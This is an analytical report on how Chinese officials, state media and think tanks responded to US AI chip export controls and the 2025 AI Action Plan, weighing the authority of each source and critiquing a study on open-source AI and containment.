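# How Chinese Officials and Experts Read the Trump Administration's AI Race Policy, 2025–2026

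## Who speaks for China on American AI policy

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has described artificial intelligence as a race that the United States must win, chiefly against China. It has acted on that view through rules on who may buy American AI chips, a program to sell American AI systems abroad, and deregulation at home. Chinese officials have responded by accusing the United States of hegemonism, their term for a great power using its strength to dominate others and set rules for them. They also accuse it of technology denial, which here means keeping a country from AI chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power or AI models. They present China as the responsible power on AI safety and have asked Washington for talks about AI risk.

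Many people and newspapers in China comment on American AI policy, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. After President-elect Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president in late 2016, The Guardian reported in a headline that "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market paper. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites the episode as an example of how journalists on deadline often quote whichever Chinese source they can find fastest, whatever its authority.

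### How a Chinese position becomes public

The Chinese Communist Party debates policy mostly in private. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organization RAND, describes an internal system of restricted papers in which officials may dispute policy, and an open system of newspapers, broadcasts and government releases that carries what the leadership has decided. The decision usually takes the form of a *tifa*, a set phrase that officials repeat word for word in public to show loyalty. This is why Chinese statements on American chip rules sound so alike. Their identical wording is good evidence that the Party has an official line, but poor evidence of how strongly anyone holds it.

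An official who disagrees with a leadership judgment can stay quiet and leave out the phrase that expresses it. Open opposition has been extremely rare since Jiang Zemin's time as party leader, which ended in 2002. Howard Wang gives an early example of quiet disagreement. In 1978 the leadership declared "peace and development" the theme of the times, but leaders kept disputing the judgment, and the phrase did not enter a Party Congress report until 1987. A split over AI policy might appear in the same way, but two years of statements is a short record in which to detect one.

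Chinese outlets may also be silent because they were told to be. According to a leaked order cited by The China Project, censors told outlets a week before Trump's first inauguration to use only copy from Xinhua, the state news agency, on relations with the United States, and forbade unauthorized criticism of Trump. Such leaks are hard to authenticate, but if this one is genuine, mild coverage in the weeks around a summit may reflect censors' orders more than the mood in Beijing. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* notes that researchers who want a leader's personal view generally cannot interview the leader or read committee transcripts, and have to work from scripted speeches and the party press.

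### Leaders, ministries, newspapers and scholars

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, holds that the weight of an official comment depends on its issuer's rank. Leaders' speeches and collectively approved documents carry the most authority, but they are also the most general. Xinhua's *China to resolutely oppose hegemonism, power politics* (2026) reported that the government promised in its 2026 work report to "resolutely oppose hegemonism and power politics". That statement does not indicate what Beijing would do about a particular chip rule.

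China's detailed responses to American AI policy come from two ministries. Foreign ministry spokespersons take questions on anything in the news at regular press conferences, while the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) responds to American measures on trade, export controls and sanctions. When a reporter raised new American AI rules in January 2025, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun first pointed to the commerce ministry's response, then added political points of his own. The commerce ministry's statements are therefore the better guide to what China objects to in a rule and whether it may retaliate, while the foreign ministry's are the better guide to how Beijing wants other countries to see the dispute. Both ministries state official positions, which do not reveal what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

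The *People's Daily*, the organ of the party's Central Committee, ranks highest among the newspapers. Its editorials carry the most weight, followed by articles signed "commentator" and, well below those, pieces signed by individuals. Specialists disagree about the authority of the foreign affairs commentaries it publishes under the pen name Zhong Sheng. Howard Wang calls them authoritative, if often alarmist. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment once ranked them as quasi-authoritative but later moved them to the upper end of the non-authoritative category. Xinhua belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, and tends to carry news of government work, while party doctrine tends to appear first in the *People's Daily*. A ministry statement has the ministry's authority whichever of the two carries it.

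The Global Times belongs to the *People's Daily* but has to fund itself, and Miller says nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". That may be too dismissive. Clyde Yicheng Wang, a scholar of Chinese propaganda, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* that the propaganda system uses the paper to send deliberately vague signals on sensitive subjects, which may or may not reflect the state's intentions. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that she sees the paper's early, combative pieces as a sign of domestic pressure that the government is choosing to allow, and as a guide to the limits of acceptable debate.

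A single Global Times article can mix official statements with outside commentary. *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025) begins with a commerce ministry statement, which gives China's position, and ends with comments from Ma Jihua, a telecom industry observer who speaks for himself. Ma says that Washington is rallying a "small circle" to contain China and that China's domestic operators and some of its computing centers already use Chinese chips almost exclusively.

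*China Daily* publishes in English for foreigners and is useful for showing which arguments Beijing wants them to hear. In February 2020 the US State Department designated it and four other Chinese outlets as operatives of the state, as Ding noted in an article on reporting in China. Its wording needs care because English versions of the same Chinese statement can differ. When the commerce ministry accused Washington in December 2024 of saying one thing and doing another, *China Daily*'s *Washington abusing restrictive measures* (2024) used the words "talks a good game while doing the opposite", while the Global Times titled its article *US talks one way and acts another* (2024). An argument that depends on a single English word in a Chinese statement is therefore weak until someone checks the original.

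Texts for foreign readers may also be milder in substance. *Small Wars Journal*'s *Hegemony and the Chinese Grand Strategy* (2026) argues that party officials screen these texts for sensitive words, and that the texts are less open about displacing American power. The essay is by a business student and should be given little weight, but it offers the good example of officials replacing "peaceful rise" with "peaceful development" because the first phrase sounded threatening. Within China, restrictions also vary by medium. An employee of an official outlet told Clyde Yicheng Wang that restrictions on the printed paper were at "level 9 or 10", compared with 4 or 5 for its social media accounts.

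Scholars can speak more freely than spokespersons, and three institutions matter most here. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service. CSIS, a Washington think tank that publishes translations of Chinese texts, credits CICIR with significant influence on how Chinese leaders think about foreign policy. Chinese media seldom mention the intelligence tie, according to a US government profile summarized in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011). A published CICIR article may resemble what its analysts tell the leadership, or it may be what they want outsiders to read, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

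The other two are university centers, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing and Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao 2025) is typical of what Tsinghua scholars write for Americans. The essay, which first appeared on the English-language site China-US Focus, describes Trump's program evenly. Its sharpest words, "assertive and coercive", are about Washington's treatment of American states that regulate AI rather than China.

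Fudan's Cai Cuihong spoke more frankly, and to a Chinese audience. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview that the Fudan center translated into English, Cai granted that Kimi K3, the Chinese model then alarming Washington, still lagged the strongest closed American models, according to its own technical report. Cai also rejected the idea that American pressure automatically makes Chinese AI stronger. If China responds with duplicated projects and low-grade substitutes, Cai said, pressure may entrench the gap. This conflicts with the confidence Ma Jihua expressed in the Global Times, and it reads like a caution to Chinese planners.

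Scholars can disagree in print about how strong China is and how well American policy works, but they do not necessarily speak for anyone in government. Howard Wang treats a signed article by an influential figure as one view, probably among several in circulation. He also quotes a former vice president of the Central Party School, who called internal publication the most important way for the school's experts to advise the leadership. The bluntest advice on AI probably also goes through internal publications.

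### Hegemonism

In Western strategic writing, a hegemon is a state strong enough to control others, but the Chinese word *badao* carries a moral judgment on how a state uses its strength. By its own definition, then, China can grow as powerful as it likes without becoming hegemonic. This is convenient for Beijing, but it also means that pointing to China's size does not answer a charge of hegemony, which has to be judged by conduct, including China's.

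The term appears in the preamble to China's constitution, which says that China "consistently opposes imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism", in the English text of the Constitute Project's *China (People's Republic of) 1982 (rev. 2018)* (2018). In April 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the UN General Assembly that China would never seek to be a superpower, and that if it ever played the tyrant, the world should help the Chinese people overthrow it. *Never Seek Hegemony* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still presents that speech as a binding pledge.

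The target of Chinese anti-hegemonism has changed over time, according to *The Strategic Narrative of Anti-Hegemonism* (Vogl 2021), a chapter for Austria's defense academy. The early People's Republic saw both superpowers as hegemonic threats. It then saw the Soviet Union as the main threat for nearly three decades, and the United States after the Soviet collapse. Vogl also asks whether China has itself slipped into hegemonic behavior.

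Beijing had accused the United States of technological hegemony well before Trump returned to office. A section on the subject in *China Daily*'s *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) lists the American campaign against the telecom company Huawei, controls on artificial intelligence, and pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chip exports to China. According to the section, American trade pressure in the 1980s also cut Japan's share of the semiconductor market from 50 percent to 10 percent. The lesson for Chinese readers is that Washington does this to any country that catches up, even an ally. In July 2026, the commerce ministry made a narrower version of the accusation, using the phrase "AI hegemonism".

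### Export controls and the replies to Biden

Export controls prohibit or require a license for sales of listed goods and technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most of the US controls that affect AI. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that suppliers may not serve without a license. Some of the rules also cover sales between third countries, a practice Chinese officials call "long-arm jurisdiction".

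On December 2, 2024, near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips and added 136 Chinese entities to its Entity List. The bureau said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it aimed to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and for AI with military uses. China's commerce ministry responded the same day, accusing Washington of "continuously broadening the concept of national security", abusing export controls and engaging in "unilateral bullying". It called the new rules a typical act of "economic coercion" and said China would take "necessary measures".

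The second package came on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) set out the AI diffusion rule, which covered advanced chips and the trained parameters of certain closed models. About 18 close partners of the United States were essentially exempt, about 120 countries faced caps on how many chips they could buy, and China, Russia and a few others remained shut out. China's commerce ministry repeated its points on national security and the abuse of controls, and called the rule a "blatant violation of international multilateral trade rules". It also cited American technology companies' opposition to the rule, an argument that is hard for Washington to rebut.

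A day later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs widened the argument in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). Guo said that the United States was splitting the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy", that it meant to deprive developing countries of their right to progress, and that people feared "a new tech Cold War". Guo then listed China's credentials in AI governance, including its Global Initiative for AI Governance and a UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

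Nearly all of this vocabulary was in use before Trump's second term began, so a later statement that only repeats it is weak evidence of a reaction to Trump in particular. New words, or an old word used by a more senior speaker, are stronger evidence. The word "hegemonism" does not appear in the Global Times version of either commerce ministry reply.

China has export controls of its own, so it objects to the abuse of such controls rather than to the controls themselves. Within three days of the December package, China's Ministry of Commerce was defending new limits on sales to the United States of materials such as gallium, germanium and graphite. The ministry's *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)* (2024) records its argument that the limits rested on Chinese law, protected national security and served non-proliferation. Washington had also given security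 reasons for its controls, and the State Department called the Chinese limits "coercive", an accusation much like China's own.

### The American moves, by date

- January 2025: Trump issues Executive Order 14179, which, as Xiao describes it, calls for revising or repealing rules that hinder AI innovation.
- April–May 2025: Washington requires licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, then drops the diffusion rule and warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*.
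- Late July 2025: the White House publishes America's AI Action Plan, and Trump signs three related orders.
- August 2025: the administration reverses its ban on H20 sales to China, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports.
- January 13, 2026: a new rule eases licensing for the stronger H200 class of chips, in the summary of Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).
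- March 16, 2026: the Commerce Department invites bids to export complete American AI packages, the subject of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).
- May 2026: at the Beijing summit the two governments adopt the formula "constructive relationship of strategic stability".
- July–August 2026: the two sides quarrel over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and Washington weighs curbs on Chinese models.
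- September 2026: the two governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- November 16, 2026: a new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centers abroad, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
- November 2026: the Shenzhen summit takes place.

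## China's answers to American chip export controls, 2025 to mid-2026

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration dropped Biden's AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have burdened American companies and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that earlier Biden rules still controlled chip exports to more than 40 countries. BIS also issued new guidance on the use of Chinese AI chips, the use of American chips to train or run Chinese models, and the diversion of chips through middlemen.

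The guidance on Chinese chips caused the most anger in Beijing. It mainly targeted Huawei's Ascend processors, a leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Earlier rules had kept American chips out of China, but now Washington was warning companies everywhere, including in China, against chips designed by a Chinese company. The legal basis is General Prohibition 10, which, as the law firm Freshfields explains, forbids dealing in an item when one knows, or has reason to know, of a breach of American export rules connected with it. BIS presumed that this covered the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D because, in words quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend*, such chips were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". On that presumption, a data center anywhere could break American law by running one of these chips.

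### CICIR's reading of the change

Within days, CICIR, the think tank under the Ministry of State Security, published an analysis declaring that American containment of Chinese AI had entered the "Trump 2.0 era" (CICIR 2025). Its analysts summed up the American strategy in two Chinese words, *kaiyuan* and *jieliu*. They used *kaiyuan* to mean opening up the source from which American AI spreads abroad, though the published translation misleadingly renders it as "open source". *Jieliu* means cutting off a flow, here the spread of Chinese AI to other countries. CICIR thought Washington wanted a "de-Sinicized" global AI ecosystem.

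According to CICIR, the Trump administration and the technology companies, led by Nvidia, strongly disliked the diffusion rule. They accepted that it might slow the spread of AI technology to China, but thought it would hurt American firms, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries toward China. CICIR followed the debate through months of Reuters and Bloomberg reports, as opinion moved from amending the rule to repealing it. The government then faced a deadline without a replacement rule, so it rushed out guidance, partly to spare companies confusion in the meantime and partly to signal what a new rule would contain.

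This account is accurate where it can be checked. BIS gave much the same reasons for dropping the rule and promised a replacement. But any careful reader of the American press could have written it, so CICIR's intelligence connection should not give it extra weight. The analysts' view of the American sales drive as one half of a plan against China is more distinctive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had described even Biden's rule as balancing control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals with individual countries. Washington would have had commercial reasons to sell chips abroad even if China had no AI industry.

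CICIR also predicted that controls on China in Trump's second term would "only tighten, never loosen". The prediction proved wrong within two months, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

The China Academy (2025), an English-language site for Chinese commentary, read the guidance as a move from controls based on a chip's performance to controls based on its country of origin. In its reading, the United States would punish countries that used advanced Chinese chips and reward those that bought American ones. Its example of a reward was Nvidia's agreement with Humain, a company under Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which planned a first supercomputer with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The commentary overstates the move away from performance, since the guidance applies only to chips above an existing performance threshold, which the commentary concedes BIS left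 unchanged.

The Fudan scholars Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025) had already built a theory around the word "denial". Writing in a Chinese strategy journal, they listed it with attrition, punishment and risk as strategies of war that Washington had adapted to technology. They saw denial as a means of preserving American hegemony.

American officials acknowledge that the export controls are meant to deny access to AI computing power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called "denying our foreign adversaries access" to it a matter of strategic competition and national security. The two governments disagree over whether security justifies the controls.

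### The replies of May 2025

The commerce ministry commented on the chip guidance five times in the second half of May. On May 15 its spokesperson He Yongqian called it "non-market, unilateral coercion" resting on "baseless pretexts" (MOFCOM 2025). The next day the foreign ministry's Lin Jian accused the United States of long-arm jurisdiction. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) quoted Lin as saying China would "never accept" the American action.

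BIS had meanwhile softened its press release. It first wrote that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates American export controls, then changed this to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. On May 19 China's commerce ministry replied that the wording had changed but the substance had not, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). The ministry was largely right. The presumption against Ascend chips remained in the guidance, and companies that used them without permission still risked fines, loss of export privileges and prison, as DW (2025) reported.

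The ministry also argued on May 19, less convincingly, that the guidance seriously violated the consensus the two governments had reached in Geneva on May 10 and 11. But He Yongqian's description of the Geneva results on May 15 covered tariffs, China's own countermeasures and a channel for further talks, with no mention of a promise to leave chip controls alone. The ministry was appealing to the spirit of the truce. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*, wondered whether Beijing would use the guidance as a pretext to renegotiate.

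On May 20 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the president of the Asia Society, an American organization, that Washington was seeking "a complete blockade on China's chips". Wang far outranks a ministry spokesperson, which suggests the anger was more than routine. Bishop connected the anger to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap open-weight models had raised Beijing's confidence earlier that year. If China hoped to supply the developing world with free models, an American warning against using the chips that would run them threatened that plan as well as Huawei.

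The commerce ministry's written statement of May 21 went further. Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) reports that the ministry accused Washington of depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI. The ministry also warned that any organization or individual that carried out or helped carry out the American measures could face legal liability in China. In Bishop's longer translation, the statement refers to the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China passed in 2021.

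Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone to implement, or help implement, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organizations. Victims can sue for compensation in Chinese courts, and since March 2025 officials have had explicit power to summon offenders and order them to stop. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* points out that the law defines little. It is unclear, for example, whether a company is already helping to implement American rules when it checks whether its Ascend chips might breach them. The law also has no waiver for companies facing conflicting demands from the two governments. Foreign firms with business in both countries face the hardest choice, since a Chinese firm that uses Chinese chips at home can more easily ignore American rules.

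The record suggested that the threat was less dangerous than it sounded. Geopolitechs found one publicly known case under Article 12, in which a Chinese shipbuilding contractor recovered nearly 100 million yuan from a European client that had withheld payment because of American sanctions. A year later Beijing used a related power, but in a dispute over trade with Iran rather than chips. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the commerce ministry issued its first order under China's 2021 blocking rules on May 2, 2026, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five refineries.

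The charge about other countries' rights has some merit. A foreign company that might have bought Ascend chips now had to weigh American penalties. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, described a possible American policy of confining Huawei to its home market while the United States locked in customers everywhere else, and said BIS had drafted measures consistent with that policy. But the immediate loss to those countries was probably small. Bishop judged in May 2025 that China could not make enough AI chips even for its own market for the next few years, which left few to export.

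The ministry repeated its objections at its May 22 press conference and said on May 29 that it had lodged formal representations with Washington, according to MOFCOM's records for those days. In these replies, it called the American allegation that the chips were made in breach of export controls baseless but did not otherwise address it.

### The H20 and H200

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that sales could resume. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had put the approval "in the trade deal with the magnets", meaning the agreement under which China would resume rare earth shipments.

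The commerce ministry contradicted Lutnick on July 18. As translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), it said that Washington had already lifted the restrictions discussed at trade talks in London and had then "taken the initiative" to allow H20 exports. If the decision was not a concession, China owed nothing in return. The ministry then asked Washington to lift more restrictions and repeated its complaint about the Ascend guidance.

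Beijing had not yet turned against Nvidia. A day earlier, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said he hoped the company would offer Chinese customers "high-quality and reliable products and services", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to remove more trade restrictions following Nvidia chip nod* (2025). State media were more suspicious. In *Beware of the US "chip card"*, Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang (2025) told *China Daily* readers not to mistake the approval for a full change of policy.

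American officials supplied much of the evidence for this suspicion. Lutnick told reporters that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, because "we want to keep China using it". David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the sales would deprive Huawei of a giant market share in China that it could use to compete globally. China Daily's editorial *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) quoted both men and argued that Washington had reversed itself to stop Huawei's Ascend chips. The editorial took its claim about American intentions from the officials themselves, but it overreaches when it treats China's progress in chips as the whole explanation, since Nvidia also stood to recover billions of dollars in sales.

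On July 21, 2025, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", hidden means of controlling a device or extracting data from it. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain such risks in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) traces the summons to American proposals for location checks in exported AI chips, meant to catch smuggling. A bill in Congress would have required the checks, and the AI Action Plan had just recommended exploring them. The regulator also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

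Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or allowed remote access. The regulator had offered no technical evidence of either in the H20, and a proposal to put location checks in future chips does not show what is in existing ones. Still, China has reason to worry about future shipments when the United States openly discusses such checks.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the available fines were trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. The larger danger was a formal cybersecurity review like the one the American memory chip maker Micron failed in 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of Micron too.

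A media campaign followed. Many foreign reporters wrote that the *People's Daily* had published a commentary entitled "How can I trust you, Nvidia?", but China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it had never run in the newspaper. A young commentary editor had written it for the paper's WeChat account, with a chatty accompanying video. It was still official pressure, but much less authoritative than a signed commentator's article in the print edition. On August 10 Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Two days later Bloomberg reported in a headline, listed by the Hoover Institution (2025), that China was urging firms to avoid the chip.

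Beijing objected both when Washington withheld technology and when it allowed its sale. Both objections would make sense if Beijing's main concern was dependence on a supplier that the American government could cut off. Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei's home market, or to appear reluctant so that it would be offered a better chip. It may have had all three motives.

In January 2026 Washington eased licensing for the stronger H200, which weakened the complaint that China was being offered only inferior chips. But it did not convince Chinese analysts that the policy had changed for good. A July 2026 report by Shanghai University of International Business and Economics for companies expanding abroad described American policy since the start of the year as "restrict, relax, tighten again". It advised Chinese firms to prepare for limits on cloud services, demands to prove where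 their technology came from, and scrutiny of their foreign financing and open-source models. The report's description fits events better than CICIR's prediction of steady tightening. According to Rhodium Group, the policy followed this pattern because the administration lacked a coordinated technology policy and was pursuing containment and deal-making at the same time.

### The statement of June 2026

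On May 31, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened controls again, moving to stop the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, CGTN reported. On June 4, a reporter asked China's commerce ministry about the closing of these "regulatory loopholes", and He Yongqian answered briefly. Xinhua reported the answer in Chinese in *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"* (Huang and Xie, 2026) and in English in *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

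The table compares MOFCOM's answer with three of its earlier statements: the two from May 2025 and one from September 2025 protesting new additions to the Entity List. All four accuse the United States of abusing export controls, harming Chinese companies and endangering supply chains. These are stock phrases that give almost no information about any one measure, but the statements differ in other ways.

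| | May 15, 2025 | May 21, 2025 | September 2025 | June 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion or bullying | "unilateral coercion" | "unilateral bullying" | "unilateralist and bullying practices" | Not mentioned |
| Harm to other countries' development | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| When Washington should correct itself | "immediately" | "immediately" | "immediately" | "as soon as possible" |
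| What China will do | "firm measures" | "resolute actions", and legal liability for those who comply | "necessary measures" | Not mentioned |

In May 2025 the ministry added a legal warning to its answer. In September it asked what Washington meant by sanctioning Chinese companies two days before trade talks in Spain. The June 2026 answer added nothing new and dropped several earlier elements. It was mild by the ministry's own standard, although CGTN called the remarks "sharp". The softer deadline is also in the Chinese text, which uses *jinkuai*, "as soon as possible".

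The June answer was brief probably mainly because the Beijing summit had taken place only weeks before, in May 2026. The spoken format may also have played a part, since spoken answers are usually shorter than written statements, but He Yongqian had promised firm measures at a regular press conference on May 15, 2025. At the June press conference, He Yongqian did not defend the subsidiaries' purchases and said that a planned framework for mutual tariff cuts would be a "correct step" by Washington. The ministry seems to have wanted its objection on record without disturbing the tariff talks.

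### Does denial speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Chinese officials often add that the controls will fail. On May 19, 2025, the commerce ministry compared Washington to someone who lifts a stone and drops it on their own foot. The argument is that companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and the revenue and experience will make it a stronger rival.

Some Americans agree. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of Biden's presidency. Huang had a commercial interest in saying this because he wanted to sell chips in China, but Sacks used the same reasoning to defend the H20 sales. In August 2025 the Chinese chip designer Cambricon reported a 4,300 percent jump in revenue, while Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China (Paoli 2025, *Nvidia's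 China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). The jump was that large because Cambricon had sold very little a year earlier, but it is still good evidence that Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia cannot sell.

Sales of Chinese chips do not show that China will end up with more computing power, or better AI, than it would have had with free access to American chips. A company may buy a Chinese chip because it is good or because nothing else is for sale, and the sales figures look the same in both cases. The figures became even harder to interpret after August 2025 because Beijing was steering buyers away from the H20.

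Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, asked whether American pressure had moved Chinese developers toward open AI models and software, which nobody abroad can easily withdraw. They counted "forks" on GitHub, the code-sharing site, around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidized American chipmaking, and the export control packages of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in their own account, usually to use or change it. The researchers compared projects related to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with other projects, and Chinese activity with American.

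After the four events, weekly forks (copies) per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese rise was about twelve times larger but amounted to only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The gap was widest around the controls that directly limited computing power. Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in papers about working with less computing power, for example by compressing models or adapting them efficiently.

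The study has serious limits as evidence that controls backfire:

- It identifies countries by the clock. The researchers assigned activity up to hour 17 of the day to China and later activity to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours take in the whole European working day and the morning on the American East Coast.
- The figures on research compare numbers of contributions rather than shares. China's total output of AI papers was growing fast, which would raise its count in almost any topic.
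- DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, within five weeks of the last event. Some of the copying may reflect interest in a strong new model.
- All four events took place under Biden, so the results do not cover the Ascend guidance or the H20 reversal.

Jin and colleagues report an association and do not claim that it is causal. They also note that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the chip controls escalated, and Beijing had linked openness to innovation as early as 2015. American pressure may have strengthened a policy that China already had. The data fit this explanation better than the stronger claim in Chinese commentary.

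Releasing open models also does not make China independent of American hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 and its successor R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. These models are good evidence that Chinese engineers can do a lot with restricted American chips, but not that China can do without them.

Two signs suggest that chips were still scarce. Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer in the summer of 2025 because demand was strong, according to a Reuters report that *China Daily* itself cited. Chinese customers therefore wanted even a weakened American chip. In 2026 Washington was still trying to stop Chinese companies from obtaining Blackwell processors through subsidiaries abroad, which few would do if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. Neither sign shows how large the shortage was, and Bishop's estimate of Chinese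 production dates from May 2025.

The controls can hold back Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers at the same time. The harm to developers probably matters more over a few years, because building a chip industry takes longer than training a model, but the help to chipmakers could matter more over a decade if the protected companies catch up. Between May 2025 and June 2026, China's commerce ministry repeatedly urged Washington to end its restrictions. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought they were already helping China on balance.

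## How Chinese scholars and officials read America's AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 to China again, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its fullest statement of AI policy so far. The plan, titled "Winning the Race", describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts only three substantive references to China by name. The White House wants government testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. It objects to Chinese companies' efforts to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it notes that China rapidly expanded its electric grid while American capacity stagnated. Elsewhere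 the plan refers to "adversaries" and "rivals".

The White House tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit some AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also wants to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk.

Trump signed three executive orders the same day. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) is the basis for the later program to sell complete American AI systems abroad. Another order speeds up permits for data centers and, as ExecutiveGov reported, offers them loans, grants and tax incentives. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", aims to keep ideological bias out of the models that federal agencies buy.

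### A mild official answer

At the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference the next day, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked about the plan, describing it as meant to cement American dominance and stay ahead of China. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025), Guo replied in two sentences that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that the emphasis "should not be on confrontation and competition" but on sharing the benefits. He did not name the United States or the plan.

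Six months earlier, when asked about Biden's diffusion rule, Guo had accused Washington of dividing the world to maintain its supremacy. The new plan was easier to criticize on those grounds because its first sentence includes the phrase "global dominance," but he did not criticize it.

The ministry had good reasons for restraint. The plan consists of recommendations, more than 100 according to CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), so China had no new restriction to protest. Washington had just relented on the H20, and the two governments were due to hold trade talks in Sweden within the week. China was also about to host the World AI Conference in Shanghai under the theme "Global Solidarity in the AI Era", and a quarrel with Washington would have distracted from it. The ministry has not explained its choice, and any of these reasons could have been enough.

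On July 29, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the Shanghai conference and spoke at length about China's own governance plan, released three days after the American one. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025) contains no question or comment about the American plan.

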